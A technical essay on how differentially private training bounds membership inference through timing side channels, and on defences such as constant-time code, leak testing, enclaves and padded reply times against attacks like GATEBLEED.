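Differentially private training limits how much any one example can change the model's weights at each step, and adds random noise to the combined change. This guarantees that adding or removing one record can raise the probability of any training outcome from p to at most e^ε p + δ. A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure, often around one in 100,000.

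Some researchers say that this fails against timing attacks. For a finished model, that can't be right. Suppose an attacker times the model on a record x and then decides whether to flag x as a member. If m stands for a model that training might produce, then

P(flag | x used) = Σ P(m | x used) × P(flag | m)

where the sum runs over all possible models. The last factor is the chance that the attacker flags x after timing model m. It is the same whether or not x was in the training set, because x's membership can affect the timing only by changing the model. The guarantee limits how much the other factor can change, so

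true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

*That which we call private* (Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues, 2019) states this limit for any test on the output of a private program. The limit covers running time, cache traces and power consumption as well as scores. Neither a more precise clock nor a million repeated timings help the attacker, because every measurement comes from the same model.

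How much the limit protects depends heavily on ε. Ignoring δ, the largest possible share of members found is:

| ε | At 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 55% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

With ε = 1, an attacker who tests 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are members, could flag at most 27 members along with 990 non-members. With ε = 8, e^ε is 2,981, so the same formula gives a limit far above 100%. The 99.97% comes from a second limit, on how few members the attacker can miss. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) describes the guarantee as restricting both error rates, so that if either is multiplied by e^ε, the two still add up to at least 1 − δ. When the rate of missed members is multiplied by 2,981, this means the attacker must miss at least 0.03% of them, which is no real protection.

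A large ε may still help in practice, because the guarantee has to hold against an attacker who knows every other training record. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) analyses a weaker attacker, for whom the training set is a random half of a larger pool. Erlingsson and colleagues measured the gap between the limit and an actual attack on a simple classifier of shopping records:

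| ε | Training accuracy, relative to ordinary training | Members found at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 71% | 7.8% |
| 100 | 92% | 8.9% |

At ε = 10 the guarantee allows almost perfect membership inference, yet this attack barely beat guessing, which would find 5%. The attack was a simple loss threshold, and a stronger one might have found more. The table also shows that the strong guarantee at ε = 1 left the classifier nearly useless.

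Better analysis can strengthen the guarantee without adding noise. For the model listed at ε = 10, an older way of calculating the guarantee gives ε = 8,421. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) sets the noise to limit membership inference directly. One setting in its experiments keeps the true-positive rate at most ten percentage points above the false-positive rate. That limit alone would allow an attacker to find 10.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but a closer analysis of the same noise lowers this to 0.92%.

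### Where differential privacy stops protecting

The argument above covers a finished model, but not the running time of a private program that is still working with the original records. Suppose a hospital lets analysts ask for noisy counts of its patients, and an analyst writes a query that pauses for a second when it reaches Mrs Hale's record. The delay reveals that she is in the database, even though the noise hides her effect on the count.

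Running time can also reveal the size of the noise. *A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (Ratliff and Vadhan, 2024) describes earlier work showing that some programs take longer to generate larger noise values. If a program reports 103 patients and its running time reveals that the noise had size 3, the true count must be 100 or 106. *Securing Unbounded Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (2025) cites the same two problems, slow queries and noise that leaks through timing, as ways running time can break the guarantee. Both are real failures, but neither involves timing a finished model on a chosen input.

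Training a model can leak information in the same way. In *OLIVE*, an attacker who watches memory accesses while a server combines participants' updates sees more than the final weights. The guarantee would have to cover those accesses too, or the program would have to make them independent of the data.

A privacy proof for the training step does not cover the steps around it. Debenedetti and colleagues showed that removing duplicates before training can let one record decide whether many others stay in the training set. A vocabulary fitted to private text, or an output filter that stores it, can also reveal records that private training did not expose. An early-exit threshold can do the same. If a developer adjusts the threshold until 80% of some private images exit early, those images influence every later running time. The developer can avoid this by choosing the threshold on public data,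 or can add noise to the choice and count the privacy loss towards ε.

Differential privacy for single records gives a weaker guarantee for groups of records. With δ = 0, a guarantee of ε for one record becomes kε for k records, so ε = 1 for one photograph becomes ε = 10 for ten. Differential privacy for single records may therefore do little against dataset inference. To protect someone who contributed many photographs, the developer has to treat them all as one record, which requires more noise.

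Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can affect a model, so it doesn't protect a photograph that a user sends to the trained model. That model can still take a different execution path for a cat than for a ship. Extending the guarantee to the user's photograph would make the model give nearly the same distribution of answers for every photograph, so its answers would be of little use.

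### The claims against differential privacy

Kalyanapu and colleagues write that neither score masking nor differential privacy works against GATEBLEED, because the attack doesn't use the model's outputs. This is a good reason to dismiss score masking, but not differential privacy. The attack can learn about membership only through the weights, and differentially private training limits how much the weights depend on any one example. They didn't test the attack on a differentially private model.

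GATEBLEED found 78% of members at a false-positive rate of 16%. If the model had been trained with differential privacy at ε = 1, no attack could have found more than about 43% at that rate. Finding 78% would require ε above about 1.6. An experiment could have tested these limits. The paper is right, however, that differential privacy wouldn't hide which expert processes a user's input.

Shukla and colleagues claim to have bypassed differential privacy by timing a network before and after adding 1,000 images to its training set. But ε is multiplied by the number of records that change, so even an ε of 0.1 for one image would become 100 for 1,000 images, which is too large for the privacy guarantee to mean anything. They also don't report ε for this experiment.

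On six networks trained with differential privacy, running time still distinguished 69% to 96% of the pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, by the paper's loose criterion. This fits the theory well, since differential privacy was never meant to protect the image being processed.

### Making execution the same for every input

Constant-time code, which cryptographers have used for decades, can protect both training records and current inputs from timing and memory attacks. The program must not branch on secret data, use secret data to choose a memory address, or run instructions whose running time depends on the values they process.

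A program can often replace a branch with arithmetic. To compute ReLU, for example, it compares the input with zero and creates a mask of 32 ones if the input is positive or 32 zeros otherwise. It then takes the bitwise AND of the mask and the input, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns the rest into zero. The program executes the same instructions either way.

Tyvodar, Rechberger and colleagues (2026), in *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers*, used this approach for several activation functions on an ARM Cortex-M4. They replaced the usual routines for sigmoid and tanh with a fixed fraction of two polynomials, which always takes the same number of operations:

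| Function | Ordinary code, cycles | Constant-time code, cycles |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | about 12 | 88 |
| Sigmoid | about 221 | 88 |
| Tanh | about 403 | 88 |

Sigmoid and tanh became faster because the fraction takes less time to compute than the standard routines. The largest error in tanh was less than 0.0001, which would rarely matter to a classifier. ReLU became more than seven times slower, but the slower version was needed only to hide which function the network uses. The compiler had already turned the ordinary ReLU into code without a branch, so it took about 12 cycles whatever the input. A developer who only wants to protect inputs could keep the ordinary ReLU.

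Nakai and colleagues found a leak in ReLU on the same type of processor, so the compiled program matters more than the source code. Tyvodar and colleagues warn that optimising a whole program at once can reintroduce branches. They timed each function separately with interrupts turned off, and didn't measure the effect on a complete network.

Large models need other changes, such as an oblivious token lookup, which reads every row of the table and keeps only the one it needs. With 32,000 tokens and 4,096 numbers per row, this takes about 262 million operations per token if the program multiplies each row by 0 or 1 and adds the results. That is less than 2% of the 14 billion operations a 7-billion-parameter model already performs per token. But nearly all the multipliers are zero, so hardware or software that skips multiplications by zero would bring the leak back.

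Running every expert in a mixture-of-experts model takes much more computation and would remove the main reason for choosing that design. A model without experts or early exits avoids the problem but may need more computation for the same quality.

Even a language model that does identical work for every token produces replies of different lengths. Hiding the length requires padding the replies. If the average reply has 200 tokens and the service always generates 1,000, it does five times as much work. Rounding each length up to one of a few fixed sizes takes less work and reveals only the approximate length.

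### Finding leaks in library code

A developer can look for leaks by running a program on two sets of inputs and comparing the measurements. A common method from cryptography, test vector leakage assessment (TVLA), usually compares averages, so it can miss a leak. Suppose one input always takes 100 cycles, while another takes 90 or 110 with equal probability. The averages are the same, but a single measurement is enough to tell the inputs apart. *Beyond TVLA* (2026) proposes testing neural networks with the Anderson-Darling test, which compares whole distributions and could detect this difference.

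A statistical test can only find leaks that the chosen inputs trigger, and as Dunsche and colleagues showed, correlated timings can produce false alarms. Another approach records the program's instructions and memory addresses for two inputs and looks for the first difference. This points to the responsible code and isn't affected by noise, but it may report differences too small for any attacker to measure.

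Finding leaks requires inspecting the standard mathematics library as well as the machine-learning library. Spielman and colleagues surveyed popular machine-learning libraries and found widespread use of activation functions that leak information about the input because their memory accesses depend on it. Many of these leaks come from the mathematics library that the functions call. Sigmoid and tanh, for example, use an exponential function that commonly returns early for extreme inputs and takes a different path for inputs very close to zero.

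A record of instructions and addresses also misses differences inside the processor. Spielman and colleagues describe an earlier attack that exploited the extra time some Intel-compatible processors take to multiply numbers extremely close to zero. The program executes the same instructions and reads the same addresses, but its running time depends on the data. Developers therefore need to time the finished program on the hardware that will run it.

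### Separating the attacker from the model

An operator can also remove what the attacker and victim share. For instance, if a provider never puts two customers on one processor core, it blocks the version of GATEBLEED in which the attacker times AMX directly, and it doesn't have to keep AMX powered. This doesn't stop remote attackers from timing the model's replies, and it may leave some cores partly idle. Separate prefix caches also reduce efficiency, by an amount that depends on how much text customers would otherwise share. That share was between 9% and 63% in three datasets that Chu and colleagues examined.

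Separating programs from each other doesn't protect against whoever controls the machine. Secure enclaves prevent the operating system from reading the model's memory, but the operating system can still observe the enclave's pattern of memory accesses, sometimes more clearly than another program on the same machine could.

Spielman and colleagues write that Intel's SGX does not guarantee protection against timing and memory side channels. They recovered a small network's first-layer weights from an SGX enclave to within 1% on average, using only about 20 runs per weight. Kalyanapu and colleagues also observed the AMX delays from inside an enclave.

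Newer systems, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV, protect a whole virtual machine. Developers can move existing software into one with few changes, but the software keeps any leaky branches and table lookups. NVIDIA's H100 graphics processor has a confidential mode that encrypts data travelling to and from the main processor. NVIDIA disables the performance counters in this mode to block attacks that use them. But encryption doesn't hide how long a job takes or how much data it transfers. When Asher and colleagues reported timing differences in ordinary Intel and NVIDIA hardware, both companies recommended defences in software.

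Enclaves and differential privacy protect against different people. An enclave can stop the server's owner from reading patients' records during training, but a customer may still be able to infer membership from the finished model. Differentially private training limits what that customer can learn, but doesn't stop the owner from reading the records. Duy and colleagues note that several systems combine the two.

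### Hiding the running time

Delaying every reply until the slowest possible run would have finished stops reply times from leaking information. But if a few inputs take much longer than the rest, the overhead can be far higher than FEATUREBLEED's 7%.

An option with less overhead is to release replies only at one of k fixed times. Each reply time then has only k possible values, so it reveals at most log₂(k) bits. With releases after 10, 20, 40 and 80 milliseconds, k is 4 and the limit is two bits per request. A reply ready after 12 milliseconds is sent at 20, and one ready after 45 is sent at 80.

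Leaking two bits can still be too much, because membership is a yes-or-no question that even one bit could answer. If a network has two exits and the service uses a separate release time for each, padding does not hide which exit an image took.

By repeating a request, an attacker can also estimate its average running time much more precisely than a single rounded time would allow. Suppose a run takes 9.9 milliseconds on average, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 0.2 milliseconds. About 31% of the replies will miss the 10-millisecond release, and the attacker can estimate the average by counting them. Leaving a wide gap between typical running times and the release times reduces this problem.

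*Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) describes an adaptive form of padding called predictive mitigation. The service predicts a running time and delays every reply until that time has passed. If a run takes longer, the service raises the prediction for all later runs.

For example, the prediction might start at 10 milliseconds and double when necessary, up to 160. It can rise at most four times, so the reply times reveal only when those rises happened. Over 1,000 requests, this is at most about 35 bits, compared with about 2,300 if each reply could use any of the five times. However, one slow request delays every later reply. An attacker could cause this, for instance, by sending an object detector an image designed to produce thousands of boxes.

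Random delays are a much weaker defence if the attacker can repeat the measurement. Tyvodar and colleagues added random delays to three activation functions and tried to identify which one was running. The delays averaged about 10 microseconds and had the same distribution for all three functions, so the differences between their average running times remained. The correct function was clearly the leading candidate after about 2,000 measurements.

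The defence is probably weaker than even that figure suggests. The average times for sigmoid and tanh were 12.4 and 14.5 microseconds, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, averaging about 100 measurements would distinguish them with 1% error. The randomly delayed functions also took roughly 10 to 14 times as long as the constant-time versions, which were the stronger defence.

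Random delay can give a privacy guarantee if the delay is sized correctly and the number of measurements is limited. Ratliff and Vadhan first limit how much one record can change a program's running time, then choose the delay to hide that change. If one record can add a millisecond, delay drawn from the Laplace distribution, a standard choice, has to average about 130 milliseconds to reach ε = 0.1 and δ of one in a million. Adding the ε values over 100 independent measurements gives a total of 10.

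If the slowest run is only a millisecond longer than the fastest, padding hides the difference by adding at most a millisecond to each run. Calibrated delay makes more sense for a database query that could take hours in the worst case but whose running time depends little on any one record. Ratliff and Vadhan's proofs assume an idealised computer on which every instruction takes the same time, so applying the method to real hardware needs further work.

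Operators can also make the attacker's measurements less precise. Kalyanapu and colleagues estimate that hiding the longest AMX delay would take a clock with a resolution of 10 microseconds, while Chrome's has a resolution of 5. Their estimate is too optimistic, because the delay lasts about 10 microseconds and would still add a tick to nearly every reading. Even a 100-microsecond clock would show an extra tick about one time in ten.

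Detecting the attack as it happens may be even harder. Kalyanapu and colleagues tested three detectors that look for suspicious patterns in hardware counters. After retraining, the detectors recognised GATEBLEED at most 10% of the time, compared with 63–100% for five older attacks. The older attacks cause repeated cache misses or other unusual activity, whereas GATEBLEED times a single ordinary instruction.
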